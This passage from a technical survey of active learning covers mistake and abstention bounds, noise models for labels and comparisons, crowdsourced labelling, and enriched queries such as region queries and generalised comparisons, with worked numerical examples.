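2. When a new example arrives, calculate how far the total would fall if its label were positive, and how far if it were negative.
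3. If one of the labels would make the total fall by a large amount, predict the other. If neither would, abstain.

Each mistake makes the total fall sharply, and the total can rise only slowly, so the learner makes few mistakes. It also seldom abstains on genuine examples, because by the definition of inference dimension, any k past examples include one whose label follows from the answers about the others. A wrong label for that example would remove the true set of answers from the count. The expected number of errors is Õ(T^(1−1/k)), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. For half-planes, k = 5, which gives Õ(T^(4/5)).

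The count doesn't need all the answers. Edelman and Goel define the certificate dimension, which replaces them with any short summary, or certificate, of k − 1 examples. For some fixed m, any m labelled examples must include k such that the certificate of k − 1 of them, together with the known labels, determines the label of the remaining one. For half-planes, the certificate only has to record which of two points has the higher score. Once the learner has seen one example of each class, the certificate dimension is 3, with m = 7, and the bound improves to Õ(T^(2/3)). Ignoring the hidden factors, the earlier bound is about 63,000 errors on a stream of a million examples, and the new one is 10,000.

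Edelman and Goel left open whether halfspaces in three or more dimensions, where the inference dimension is infinite, are learnable in this setting. In the same month, Yu and Blanchard (2026) showed that they are. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* gives an algorithm for linear classifiers whose errors become a vanishing fraction of T, even if the adversary reacts to the learner. If the adversary fixes its examples in advance, the same holds for every class with finite VC dimension.

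Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues then improved both half-plane bounds to about √T, without using inference dimension, in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026). Their learner tracks sets of past examples whose labels could still take any combination of values, given all the other labels. A set of size s contributes β^s to a total, for a small number β. Each new example multiplies the total by at most 1 + β, each mistake reduces it by at least a quarter, and it never falls below 1, so the learner makes at most about 3.5βT mistakes. The learner abstains on about d/β genuine examples, where d is the VC dimension, once a refined weighting removes a logarithmic factor. With β = √(d/T), the combined number of mistakes and abstentions is of order √(dT), and for some classes no learner can do better.

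This bound assumes that the adversary fixes its examples in advance. Against an adversary that reacts, the bound on abstentions for linear classifiers with p features has an extra factor of p⁵ log⁵ T. If the unstated constants are 1, then with two features and with mistakes and abstentions balanced, the bound on their total falls below T only for streams of roughly a billion examples or more. For streams of realistic length, certificate dimension gives the stronger guarantee against such an adversary.

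In this setting the learner is given the true label of every example, so finite VC dimension is enough. An infinite inference dimension is an obstacle only when the learner's queries are counted.

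## When answers are wrong

Because inference treats every answer as certain, a single false comparison can produce many false labels.

### How one false comparison spreads

Suppose the points q = (2, 2), p = (1, 4) and r = (5, 1) from the cone algorithm have true scores 1, 0.4 and 1.1. All three are positive, and p has the lowest score. If the comparison of p and q returns the wrong answer, the learner takes q to be the lowest and labels every point in the cone at q positive. The point y = (3, 5) lies in that cone, because y = q + 2(p − q) + (r − q), but its true score is 1 − 1.2 + 0.1 = −0.1. The learner can't detect the mistake, because some halfspace fits both the three labels and the false order. It also never returns to y, because it samples only unlabeled points.

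Mistakes like this are almost certain in a long run of queries. The cone algorithm used up to about 2,400 queries to label a million points in the plane. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, about 24 answers will be wrong, and the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 30 billion.

Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, studied systems that skip any question whose answer follows from earlier ones. If every rule has the form "if A, then B" and the questions come in random order, skipping does no harm on average. A false answer that would corrupt k facts is accepted only if its question comes first among those k, which has probability 1/k, so it produces one false fact on average. This no longer holds when rules combine several answers. If k two-premise rules share one premise, a false answer about that premise produces about 0.89√k false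 facts on average, or 89 for 10,000 rules. The cone algorithm also combines answers, since it labels each point from the label of q and two comparisons, and thousands of points can depend on the same three answers.

### Three models of noise

How much a learner can do about false answers depends on where they occur. The literature uses three main models of these errors, each with one version for labels and another for comparisons.

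| Noise | Labels | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Massart | Each is right with probability at least ½ + λ | Each is right with probability at least ½ + λ |
| Tsybakov | Right with probability about ½ + m·s^(κ−1), where s is the point's absolute score | The same, where s is the difference between the two scores |
| Adversarial | An adversary falsifies the labels of a share ν of the examples | An adversary reverses a share ν′ of random pairs, counting only pairs with opposite true labels |

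Under Massart noise with λ = 0.25, no question has more than a one-in-four chance of a wrong answer. Under Tsybakov noise, that chance can approach one half. With κ = 2 and m = 1, a point that scores 0.1 gets the right label 60 per cent of the time, and one that scores 0.01 gets it 51 per cent. Likewise, a doctor comparing two almost equally sick patients is close to guessing, even if both are clearly sick. A larger κ widens the range where answers are close to guesses, and κ = 1 gives Massart noise. In all three models, the error ε is how often the learner disagrees with the best rule, because no learner can predict the noise.

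Hopkins and colleagues, in their paper on noise, assume that the same question always gets the same answer, as when an expert misreads an X-ray the same way each time. A learner can then gain new evidence about a point only by asking about other points. If repeated answers erred independently, the learner could instead ask each question many times and take the majority. With λ = 0.25, the majority of 111 answers would be wrong less than once in a million.

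This assumption rules out some data. If a single example made up half of the distribution, no learner could label it correctly with probability above ½ + λ. Hopkins and colleagues therefore require continuous distributions, in which no single example has positive probability. They say their results also cover features of limited precision, although such data are not strictly continuous. The extension is plausible only when no single combination of feature values is common, which excludes many tables of yes-or-no features.

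### Sorting, grouping and voting

Xu and colleagues avoid inference altogether. Their method, Active Data Generation with Adversarial Comparisons (ADGAC), keeps the noise-free plan of sorting and then searching for the boundary, but searches among groups of points instead of single points. For a sample of n points and a target error ε, it works as follows:

1. Sort the points by noisy comparisons, using quicksort. This method picks a random point, compares all the others with it, and sorts those above and those below in the same way. For each pair, choose at random which point to present first, since that may influence the answer.
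2. Cut the sorted list into groups of εn/2 points.
3. Take the middle group, request the labels of a few random members, and follow the majority. If it is positive, continue in the lower half of the list, and otherwise in the upper half.
4. When one group is left, label everything above it positive and everything below it negative. Give the group itself the majority label of its queried members.

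With 10,000 points and ε = 0.01, the list has 200 groups of 50, and the search takes about eight steps. Each step uses 25 labels, so the search uses about 200 labels in total, after well over 100,000 comparisons.

Human comparisons can be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Quicksort still produces an order. On average over its random choices, that order places a positive point below a negative one in as many pairs as the answers did. If pairs with the same label also count, one false comparison in a long list puts close to two pairs in the wrong order on average, according to Gui and Shen's analysis.

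The share ν′ of false comparisons that ADGAC tolerates follows from counting pairs. If εn/2 positive points were ranked below εn/2 negative ones, at least ε²n²/4 pairs would be in the wrong order. With fewer misordered pairs than that, no two groups can both be badly mixed, so the votes are correct everywhere except perhaps at the boundary. Therefore ν′ is of order ε²δ. The factor δ is there because the guarantee must hold with probability 1−δ and not only on average.

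For ε = 0.01, ε² is one pair in 10,000. A judge who makes mistakes only when both examples are among the 1 per cent nearest the boundary roughly meets this standard, because only one random pair in 10,000 fits that description. A judge who reverses a quarter of all positive–negative pairs does not meet it, because ν′ is then 1/8 if the classes are equally common. Xu and colleagues prove that if the labels serve only to place a threshold on the sorted list, the best guarantee on the error is √ν′, however many labels are used. For this second judge, that is 35 per cent.

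The condition allows errors in comparisons within a class, because ADGAC never needs the right order there. For example, it is unaffected if a doctor cannot rank healthy patients among themselves. The cone algorithm, by contrast, relies only on comparisons within a class.

If comparisons are often wrong but not adversarial, Xu and colleagues suggest first learning the comparison function as a separate problem. Under Tsybakov noise with exponent κ′ for comparisons, the number of comparisons needed grows like (1/ν′)^(2κ′−2). Since ν′ has to be about ε², this means on the order of 100 million comparisons for κ′ = 2 and ε = 0.01. Under Massart noise, the growth is only logarithmic if the comparison function belongs to a class that is easy to learn actively.

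### What ADGAC saves

ADGAC labels a sample but does not produce a rule, so Xu and colleagues put it inside existing active learners. In each round, the learner draws examples on which its remaining candidate rules disagree, has ADGAC label them, and drops every rule that conflicts with more than a small share of those labels. A few false labels therefore don't eliminate the best rule, whereas they would in a linear program. ADGAC's errors are not independent, so the learner must tolerate adversarial noise.

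The table gives the number of queries for a general class of VC dimension d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The disagreement coefficient θ measures how widely candidates close to the best rule disagree. The labels have adversarial noise with ν of order ε in the first row and Tsybakov noise in the second.

| Label noise | Labels, without comparisons | Labels, with comparisons | All queries, with comparisons | False comparisons tolerated |
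|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | dθ | 1 | dθ | ε² |
| Tsybakov | dθ(1/ε)^(2κ−2) | (1/ε)^(2κ−2) | θ(1/ε)^(2κ−2) + dθ | ε^(2κ) |

With comparisons, a learner needs as many labels for any class as for a threshold on a line. The total number of queries falls only under Tsybakov noise, where d is added to the noise term instead of multiplying it. For homogeneous halfspaces on centred log-concave data, the total also stops depending on θ. With 100 features, κ = 1.5 and ε = 0.01, these formulas give at least 10,000 queries for labels alone and about 200 with comparisons, of which 100 are labels. In the first row, comparisons replace labels without reducing the total.

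For some rules, θ is as large as 1/ε. One example, for points on a circle, is a half-plane that contains no points of the circle, because the half-planes close to it cut off small arcs that together cover the whole circle. In such cases ADGAC saves labels but has to sort about as many points as a passive learner would label.

### Cleaning the answers before inference

Hopkins and colleagues wanted to keep inference, because it offers something that voting does not: labels that are certain, or nearly so. Their learner therefore uses most of its queries to find a few points whose labels and order it can trust. For a class of inference dimension k, each round goes as follows:

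1. Draw a sample from the undecided points and find the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons. The boundary takes part as an extra item, and a point's label counts as its comparison with that item.
2. Cut the order into blocks. Draw a second sample of 32k + 16 points and place each of them by binary search, comparing it with all the members of a block and following the majority.
3. From the second sample, keep only points that lie several blocks away from one another and from the boundary.
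4. Give the labels and the order of these points to the linear program, and label every point that they determine.

The first step adapts a method by Braverman and Mossel, who proved that in such an order no point is likely to be more than about log n places from its true position. The order cannot be perfect if repeating a comparison always gives the same answer, because two neighbours in the true order can be told apart only by comparing them directly. Every other point lies above both or below both. With 1,000 points and a quarter of the answers wrong, about 125 of the 500 non-overlapping neighbouring pairs are reported the wrong way round. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, proved that no method can reliably keep every point within fewer than order log n places of its true position, so a learner has to leave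 gaps to produce a trustworthy order.

The second step compares a point with a whole block because repeating a single comparison would not correct an error. Each comparison in the block involves a different pair, so the errors are independent and the majority is almost always right. The second sample is necessary because adding a point to the first sample could change the best order, which would invalidate the symmetry argument behind the coverage bound. Placing points one by one avoids this problem because they do not affect each other.

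This care makes each round less effective. The proof guarantees that a round covers, on average, only 1/60 of the undecided points, compared with 3/4 when all answers are right. At these rates, it would take 274 rounds instead of four to bring the average undecided share below 1 per cent.

Hopkins and colleagues call the resulting learner ARPU, for "almost reliable and probably useful". With probability at least 1−δ_r it makes no mistakes, and with probability at least 1−δ_u its coverage is at least 1−ε.

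Labels alone cannot provide this guarantee on a circle, where no finite number of them lets an almost reliable learner cover even half of the points. They fail only because the definition forbids a mistake at any point, however improbable. In the hard case, a single point of the circle is negative, so an ordinary learner can call every point positive and have an error of zero.

### The price of a quarter of wrong answers

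Under Massart noise, the number of queries is at most of order

k · λ^(−10) · log(1/ε) · log²(1/δ_r) · log(1/δ_u),

apart from further logarithmic factors. The dependence on ε is still logarithmic, so in theory the exponential saving survives. For affine halfspaces with d features, the same method works on a wide range of distributions, including all log-concave ones, with d log³(1/ε) in place of k log(1/ε).

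The factor λ^(−10) grows quickly as λ falls. It is about 9,500 at λ = 0.4, where a tenth of the answers are wrong, about 1.05 million at λ = 0.25, and 10 billion at λ = 0.1. For half-planes, k is 5, so reaching an error of 0.01 at λ = 0.25 takes about 35 million queries, even without the two confidence factors. A passive learner under the same noise needs on the order of d/(λ²ε) labels, which is 4,800 here. If the unstated constants are 1, the active learner needs fewer answers only when the target error is below roughly one in two million.

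The formula rises 1,024-fold between λ = 0.5, where every answer is right, and λ = 0.25, where a quarter are wrong. Much of this increase probably comes from the proof rather than the problem itself. An answer that is wrong a quarter of the time still carries 0.19 bits of information, so the loss of information gives no reason to need more than about five times as many answers as without noise. One factor of λ^(−5) comes from the size of the first sample and another from the number of comparisons per point. Both result from a cautious bound on how far points move in the noisy order.

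Running time is a separate obstacle. According to Geissmann and colleagues, Braverman and Mossel's analysis gives a running time of n^(3+f), where p is the error rate and f is roughly 110,525/(1−2p)⁴. At p = 0.25 the exponent is about 1.8 million, which would make sorting even ten points infeasible.

Faster methods now exist for lower error rates. RiffleSort, by Geissmann and colleagues, takes time of order n log n and still keeps every point within order log n places with high probability. It starts from a short sorted list and repeatedly doubles it, finding an approximate place for each new item by noisy binary search and then re-sorting locally. It works for p below 1/4 if every comparison has the same error rate, and for p below 1/11 if error rates vary, as they can under Massart noise. Hopkins and colleagues note that any fast sorting method with moderate displacements would make their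 learner fast too, and RiffleSort should do so when the error rate is below 1/11. No equally fast method is yet known for all error rates below one half. There is also no known noise-tolerant learner that avoids storing its whole sample. Hopkins and colleagues left that problem open in their work on bounded memory, even for purely random errors.

### When close calls are coin tosses

Tsybakov noise removes the exponential saving itself. Suppose the learner has to decide between two boundaries about ε apart. Close to them, the labels differ from a fair coin by a bias of order ε^(κ−1), and it takes about 1/b² tosses to tell a coin with bias b from a fair one. If labels farther away give no help, the learner needs on the order of

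(1/ε)^(2κ−2)

labels. Xu and colleagues prove this bound for learners that also have comparisons, even correct ones, because comparisons cannot fix the position of the boundary. Hopkins and colleagues prove a weaker bound, of order (1/ε)^(κ−1) up to κ = 2 and 1/ε beyond, for points spread evenly over a square. Either way the cost is a power of 1/ε for every κ above 1.

Choosing which questions to ask still helps, but less. In ADGAC, the learner samples on the order of (1/ε)^(2κ−1) examples and requests labels for about a fraction ε of them. For ε = 0.01, that is 100 labels out of 10,000 examples when κ = 1.5, and 10,000 out of a million when κ = 2.

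Comparisons also make the computation easier. Xu and colleagues report that the earlier label-only method for halfspaces under Tsybakov noise does not run in polynomial time, while theirs does. A later label-only method, *Efficient Active Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2023), is efficient but needs about d(1/ε)^((8−6α)/(3α−1)) labels, where α corresponds to 1/κ. At κ = 1.5 the exponent is 4, compared with 1 for ADGAC. However, ADGAC needs very accurate comparisons to achieve this lower exponent.

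Hopkins and colleagues allow Tsybakov noise in the comparisons too. This makes sorting unsafe, because points with nearly equal scores come out in random order. Their learner therefore first looks for a set of points in which each one beats about half of the others, a sign that their scores are close together. If it finds none, it sorts as before with wider gaps. If it finds one, it uses the closeness of the scores to infer labels. Any such cluster of order d log d points contains one whose label the others determine, as long as the cluster is not too close to the boundary. If the labels in the cluster are split almost evenly, the learner abstains, because the cluster may be too close.

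The resulting bound grows like (1/ε)^(14(κ−1)). For κ = 1.5 and ε = 0.01 this is 10^14, which is far too large to be practical. Hopkins and colleagues report an improvement over the general label-only bound only for κ below 15/14. They conclude that the main advantage of comparisons here is reliability.

That advantage can be exponential in the number of features. In their example, there is a small ball around each corner of a d-dimensional cube, and one ball is negative. With labels alone, an almost reliable learner needs at least 2^(d−1) queries, even though the gap between the balls and the boundary keeps the label noise bounded. With comparisons, a number polynomial in d is enough, even though comparisons of close scores are almost random. But the polynomial is of order d^11 or higher, so on these formulas comparisons reduce the number of queries only at about 70 features or more.

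### Asking different people

An expert who is asked the same question twice may repeat a mistake that a second expert might not make. If workers err independently, majority voting works again, and so does inference from the majority answers. Suppose each of the 2,400 questions in the cone algorithm goes to 100 workers who are each right three times out of four. The chance that any majority is wrong is then below 1 per cent, and labelling a million points takes about 240,000 answers. The exponential reduction in queries remains, with an overhead of about log(1/δ)/λ² per question instead of λ^(−10).

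*Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2017) set the standard that such methods should keep the total number of labels within a constant factor of what a passive learner needs when all labels are right. Simple majority voting does not meet this standard, because a larger sample gives more chances for a mistake and so needs more workers per question. Zeng and Shen (2022), in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd with Pairwise Comparisons*, show how this affects the plan of sorting and then searching. They assume that more than half of the workers are always right and that the others may collude. If three quarters are right, then by their formulas, sorting and labelling 1,000 points with 95 per cent confidence requires about 160 workers per comparison and 50 per label.

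The solution is to sort only small samples. After training a first classifier on one small sample, the learner sorts another to find two reference examples, one just above the boundary and one just below. It then compares each new example with these two. Anything that ranks above the positive reference is positive, and anything below the negative one is negative, so a few comparisons show where the first classifier is wrong. The learner trains a second classifier to account for those mistakes and a third to settle disagreements, then takes a majority vote of the three. The number of comparisons stays within a constant factor of the sample size that passive learning needs, and the number of labels becomes a vanishing fraction of that size.

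Majorities can also be wrong. In one experiment, more than 60 per cent of respondents agreed that Philadelphia, rather than Harrisburg, is the capital of Pennsylvania. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) allows most workers to be hostile but lets the learner ask a trusted expert a fixed number of questions. If 80 per cent of workers are hostile, an overwhelming majority for an answer must include most of the honest workers, so the learner accepts that answer. When the vote is closer, the learner asks the expert and dismisses the workers who were wrong. The number of labels needed from the crowd then grows like log(d/ε), compared with d/ε without comparisons.

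But in the version with 80 per cent hostile workers, each honest worker may be wrong on at most 1.25 per cent of questions, a much stricter limit than the one in four of the earlier examples. The total number of answers also does not fall. Zeng and Shen point out that their comparisons only replace labels, and that nothing better is possible for general classes, because the lower bound for halfspaces in three dimensions applies even when every answer is right.

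## Other enriched queries and what they cost the person answering

Comparisons fail in three dimensions, but a learner that may ask any yes-or-no question doesn't have this limit, because it can always split the remaining rules into two equal groups and ask which group contains the true one. *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries* (Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis, 1990) gives the minimum number of questions when the learner knows the distribution of the examples. Let N be the smallest number of rules such that every rule in the class differs from at least one of them on less than a fraction ε of the examples. A deterministic learner then needs exactly log₂ N questions, rounded up. Allowing the learner to fail half the time lowers the bound by only about one question.

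For a pool, the learner only has to tell the possible labellings apart. Half-planes can label a million points in the plane in about 10¹² ways, so 40 questions are enough to find the right labelling, while the cone algorithm needed up to 2,400. The same argument gives about d log n questions for any class of VC dimension d and a pool of n points, which seems to make the problem trivial.

But the first of those 40 questions would have to specify half a trillion labellings. An older method, the halving algorithm, uses shorter questions. The learner predicts each label by a majority vote of the remaining rules and asks whether any prediction is wrong. If one is, the learner finds the mistake by binary search, which eliminates at least half of the rules. For the million points this takes under 1,000 questions, but many of them list several hundred thousand predictions. Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos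 (2024) point out in *Active Learning with Simple Questions* that a majority vote can divide the pool in an arbitrarily complicated way, so the learner in effect has to send its whole data set along with the question.

### The blur between a 5 and a 7

Even a short question can be too hard to answer. Around 1990 Eric Baum devised a method for training small neural networks with membership queries. Baum and Lang tested it in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, with a second network supplying the answers, and the method learned far more complicated functions than Baum's proof covered. On the larger problems, they found that backpropagation, the standard training method, got stuck after 150 hours of computing with only 90 per cent of the training data right.

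In 1992 Lang and Baum tried the method on handwritten digits, with people answering the queries. According to *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997), a typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were very inconsistent.

Better drawings would probably not have solved this, because a learner that searches for a boundary by halving moves closer to it with every question, and people are least reliable near the boundary. Angluin and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people were typically inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends. The problem could not appear in the earlier tests because a network answered the questions, and its boundary is sharp everywhere.

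One remedy is to let annotators say "I don't know" about doubtful examples, which is safer than forcing them to guess. Angluin and colleagues compare this with a model in which such examples get wrong answers. In both models an adversary chooses the affected examples, and repeating a question never changes the answer. If a learner may also propose complete rules and receive counterexamples, it can learn despite abstentions any class that it can learn in polynomial time despite wrong answers. Whether the reverse holds is open, but for at least one class the number of questions needed with wrong answers is not bounded by any polynomial in the number needed with abstentions.

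The other remedy is to restrict the learner to a family of questions that people can answer, and then find out how few it needs.

### Naming what is wrong

Suppose a rule accepts an example only if every feature lies within some range. For instance, a diner might accept a dish only if the salt, heat and cooking time are all within certain limits. With d features, the accepted examples form a d-dimensional box with sides parallel to the axes. A plain rejection doesn't show which limit the dish broke.

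Hopkins and colleagues, in their work on bounded memory, let the learner ask the diner what was wrong with a dish. In reply to this "odd-one-out" query, the diner names one feature outside its range and says whether it was too high or too low. If a dish with 8 grams of salt was too salty, every dish with 8 grams or more will fail, whatever else is in it. Any dish whose features all lie between the lowest and highest values among accepted dishes is also acceptable. The learner needs on the order of d log(1/(εδ)) queries.

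The gain is easiest to see with a single feature, where the box is an interval. With labels alone, an interval that contains only one of 1,000 points is as hard to find as a single positive point on the circle. Wang and Dughmi show that constructing new points helps for half-planes but not for intervals, because a rejected point doesn't show whether the interval lies above or below it. With answers of "too low" or "too high", the search becomes a number-guessing game, and ten questions are enough to find a positive point or show that there is none.

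Counting queries makes this method look slightly better than it is. With ten features, an answer has 21 possible values, so it can carry up to 4.4 bits, while a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. However, the bound holds whichever fault the diner mentions, so if a dish is both too salty and undercooked, the diner can name either.

The method does require the person to think in the learner's features. A diner can do this by saying a dish is "too salty", but nobody can name the pixel that stops an image from being a 7.

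### Two examples with the same reason

A decision tree tests one feature at a time against a threshold and follows the branches to a leaf, which carries the label. Each leaf is a box, and several leaves can share a label, so labels alone are nearly useless even for trees with two tests. Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data*, give an example with the points (j, −j) for whole numbers j. A tree that accepts a point only if x₁ ≥ i and x₂ ≥ −i accepts only (i, −i) from this set, so a learner may have to ask about every point.

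Hopkins and colleagues add the "same-leaf" query, which asks whether two examples end at the same leaf. Their example is asking a user whether two films that she likes belong to the same genre. Once the learner knows that several examples share a leaf, everything in the smallest box around them shares it too. For a tree with s leaves, the number of queries is of order

d s² log(1/(εδ)).

One factor of s arises because each sample must be large enough to outline s boxes. The other arises because sorting a new example into a leaf may take one question for each leaf found so far. The learner needn't know s, because it can start with a guess of 2 and double the guess whenever a fresh sample contains an example it can't yet label.

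That second factor disappears if the person can name the leaf. A loan officer who writes "rejected for low income" instead of "rejected" gives in one answer what would otherwise take several same-leaf questions. In *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions*, Black, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) study labels of this kind, where each of k classes fills a single box. They show that a simple method is as good as any, up to a constant factor. The learner repeatedly picks a random example whose label is still undetermined, asks for its label, and fills in the boxes. With d features and a pool of n examples, the number of labels needed is of order kd log(n/(kd)). For eight classes, ten features and a pool of a million, their upper bound on the average number of labels is about 4,400.

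They also worked out how many labels are needed when the questions are asked in batches. With the same figures and ignoring constants, two batches take about 18,000 labels and four take about 3,400. If the boxes are the leaves of a decision tree, on the order of d + log n labels are enough for any fixed number of leaves, although the constant in their bound grows exponentially with that number.

### Questions about whole regions

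Kontonis and colleagues study questions like "Is there a positive point among the first 500?", which they call region queries. The learner specifies a region and a label, and asks whether every pool example in that region has that label. A region can contain the whole pool, so the lower bound for questions that involve at most t points does not apply to region queries.

Kontonis and colleagues require the learner to fix the family of permitted regions before it sees the pool, which stops it from encoding its data set in the question. They measure the family by its VC dimension, treating each region as a rule. The smaller the VC dimension, the fewer bits it takes to describe a region.

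This works well for half-planes. Two lines can always cut a set of points into four parts of nearly equal size. The unknown boundary is also a straight line, so it crosses each of them at most once and passes through at most three parts. At least one part therefore has a single label, and at most eight queries, two for each part, will find it. Each round labels a quarter of the remaining points, so a million points take about 49 rounds and fewer than 400 queries. Describing a region takes four numbers.

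Something similar works for every class. If the class has VC dimension d, then a family of regions with VC dimension at most 6d allows the learner to label any n points with order d log n queries. The method repairs the halving algorithm as follows:

1. Put all possible examples in a fixed order before seeing the pool.
2. Go through the pool in that order. At each example, note the label that most of the remaining rules give it, and set aside the rules that disagree.
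3. Stop when the rules not set aside number between a third and two thirds of those at the start. This must happen at some point, because no step sets aside more than half.
4. Take one of these rules and ask two region queries about the examples passed so far: are all those that it calls positive really positive, and are all those that it calls negative really negative?

If both answers are yes, the true rule is among those not set aside; otherwise, it is among those set aside. Either result eliminates at least a third of the rules, so identifying a half-plane on a million points takes about 140 queries. The family of regions stays simple because each region is a stretch of the fixed order cut down by a single rule.

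In general, the family cannot be much simpler. For every d, Kontonis and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension d and a pool on which any family of VC dimension up to (d − 2)/3 needs a number of queries that grows like a power of n. In the hard case, the true rule makes a hidden set of examples positive, and each rival rule makes one of those examples negative. The answer is always "no" for a region that extends outside the hidden set, so only regions inside it help. A simple family contains too few regions to have large ones inside every possible hidden set.

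Some classes can still do better than this worst case. For boxes, the learner can ask questions such as "Is every dish with at least 8 grams of salt bad?" and find each side of the box by binary search. With ten features and a million dishes, that takes 20 searches of about 20 questions each. The VC dimension of the family grows only like log d.

But VC dimension measures how long it takes to state a question, not the work of answering it. In the first round for half-planes, each region holds 250,000 points. A single counterexample justifies the answer "no", but a "yes" has to hold for every point in the region. The learner labels points only after a "yes", so the regions that get this answer together cover the whole pool. An annotator who checks them by inspection therefore looks at all million points, as if the learner had asked for every label.

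Region queries save work only when the person can answer from general knowledge, as a cook can about salt, or when a machine can search the region. Kontonis and colleagues mention language models as an example of the second case. A language model has no access to the learner's pool, so it answers about a larger set of examples, where a single exception can change the answer from "yes" to "no". They give methods for boxes, unions of intervals and halfspaces that still work with such answers. Their general method does not, and it is also too slow to run on large classes.

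### Learning without storing the pool

Boosting keeps the whole pool in memory. Hopkins and colleagues asked when a learner could instead read examples from a stream and keep only a fixed number of them.

Their condition is lossless sample compression. A class has a lossless compression scheme of size k if every sample of examples with the same label contains a subset of at most k examples such that the answers about the subset determine every label that the answers about the whole sample determine. Ordinary compression schemes in learning theory only have to recover the labels of the sample itself.

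Boxes with odd-one-out queries have a scheme of size 2d. The learner keeps the accepted dishes with the lowest and highest value of each feature, and one rejected dish for each complaint, such as the least salty dish that was too salty. Trees with same-leaf queries have a scheme of size 2ds, if the learner draws conclusions one leaf at a time. Half-planes with comparison queries have a scheme of size 5, the number of points that define the widest cone.

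The learner then works as follows, with a separate store for each class:

1. Read the stream, skipping every example whose label the stored points already determine, until there are 6k new ones of the same class.
2. Ask all the permitted questions about the new and the stored points together.
3. Keep the k points that preserve the information, and discard the others.
4. Repeat for a number of rounds of order log(1/(εδ)).

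The store never holds more than 7k points, which is 35 for half-planes and 140 for boxes with ten features. A smaller ε lengthens the stream, roughly in proportion to k/ε, but doesn't enlarge the store.

A short count shows why each round makes good progress. Among 30 random positive points in the plane, some five determine the labels of the other 25. If a particular five determine the labels of less than half of the positive examples, the probability that the other 25 all fall in that part is below 2^(−25), or one in 33 million. There are about 174,000 ways to choose five or fewer of the 30 points, so the chance that the sample determines the labels of less than half of the positives is below 1 per cent.

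A finite inference dimension is necessary for learning with few queries and fixed memory, and a lossless scheme is sufficient. Hopkins and colleagues left open the gap between these two conditions, including whether halfspaces in three or more dimensions can be learned with fixed memory when the features have limited precision.

### Weighted comparisons for arbitrary halfspaces

For halfspaces, the families so far either stop at the plane or ask about whole regions. A smaller change to the comparison query removes the limit on dimension. A generalised comparison asks whether

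a·f(x₁) ≥ b·f(x₂),

where the learner chooses the weights a and b. Equal positive weights give an ordinary comparison, and b = 0 gives a label query. The weights let the learner undo the rescaling that defeats plain comparisons in three dimensions. Kane and colleagues prove that order d⁴ log d log n generalised comparisons are enough to label any n points with d features, with no condition on the data.

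The learner has to find suitable weights without knowing the rule. It can, because of a theorem that Jürgen Forster published in 2002. Provided that any d of the points are linearly independent, some linear map, followed by scaling every point to length 1, spreads them so evenly that their average squared projection onto any direction is 1/d. Whatever the true boundary is, at least a fraction 1/(2d) of the points then lie farther than 1/√(2d) from it. If fewer did, the average squared distance would be below

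1/(2d) · 1 + 1 · 1/(2d) = 1/d.

The argument for scores of comparable size now applies to that fraction of the points. In each round, the learner samples about d² points, sorts their rescaled versions and infers the labels of a fraction of order 1/d of the rest. The sorting uses generalised comparisons, because an ordinary comparison of two rescaled points is a generalised comparison of the original points. With random samples, the total number of queries is of order d³ log d log n. Removing the randomness adds the other factor of d, and a limiting argument extends the result to points that are not independent.

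Kane and colleagues suggest that people already give coarse generalised comparisons when they score examples from 1 to 10, since two scores can be compared. But with unequal weights the offset no longer cancels, so scores must be measured from the boundary. If 5.5 separates good restaurants from bad ones, an 8 counts as 2.5 and a 6 as 0.5. Ten grades also allow only small ratios. On this scale no positive example counts as more than nine times another, whereas ten of the points for which plain comparisons fail need scale factors that differ by a factor of more than 40 million. Scores from 1 to 10 may help on ordinary data, but they don't provide the answers the theorem relies on.

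Kane and colleagues ask whether the learner needs a continuous range of weights or whether some finite list of ways to combine examples would do. The question is open even in three dimensions.

### Labels of points that the learner makes up

A generalised comparison for a homogeneous halfspace is mathematically a label query about the constructed point a·x₁ − b·x₂. If the learner may construct any point, it needs far fewer queries. Geometers have studied this task, called point location, since the 1980s. Meiser's 1993 method used order d⁵ log n queries, and Ezra and Sharir later reached about d² log d log n. Hopkins and colleagues reduced this to order d log² d log(n/δ), close to the d log n that any method based on yes-or-no questions needs.

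The learner measures scores relative to a reference point r with a positive score. For a direction v, the label of v − t·r shows whether f(v) is at least t·f(r), so a binary search over t finds the ratio f(v)/f(r). Every point is a weighted sum of d perpendicular directions, so once the learner knows the ratios for those d directions accurately enough, it can estimate every score relative to f(r) and infer the label of every point that isn't too near the boundary.

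Points near the boundary caused the extra factors of d in earlier bounds. Hopkins and colleagues show that, after a rescaling like Forster's, such points leave the learner with a smaller problem. For some k between 1 and d, the learner can settle a share k/d of the remaining points with a number of queries roughly proportional to k. A round that settles few points therefore uses few queries, and the total number of queries stays close to d log n.

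The table gives the bounds for ten features and a million points, with base-2 logarithms, δ = 0.05 and constants omitted. The figure for region queries is for the computationally efficient method of Kontonis and colleagues, which also relies on Forster's theorem.

| Questions allowed | Order of growth | d = 10, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised comparisons | d⁴ log d log n | 660,000 |
| Region queries | d³ log² d log n | 220,000 |
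| Labels of constructed points, Ezra and Sharir | d² log d log n | 6,600 |
| Labels of constructed points, Hopkins and colleagues | d log² d log(n/δ) | 2,700 |
| Any yes-or-no questions | d log n | 200 |

By these formulas, generalised comparisons would save only a third of the labels for this pool, while constructed points would save almost all of them. But a point such as v − t·r may describe a patient with a negative age, whom no doctor could classify. This is a more extreme case of the problem with the blur between a 5 and a 7.

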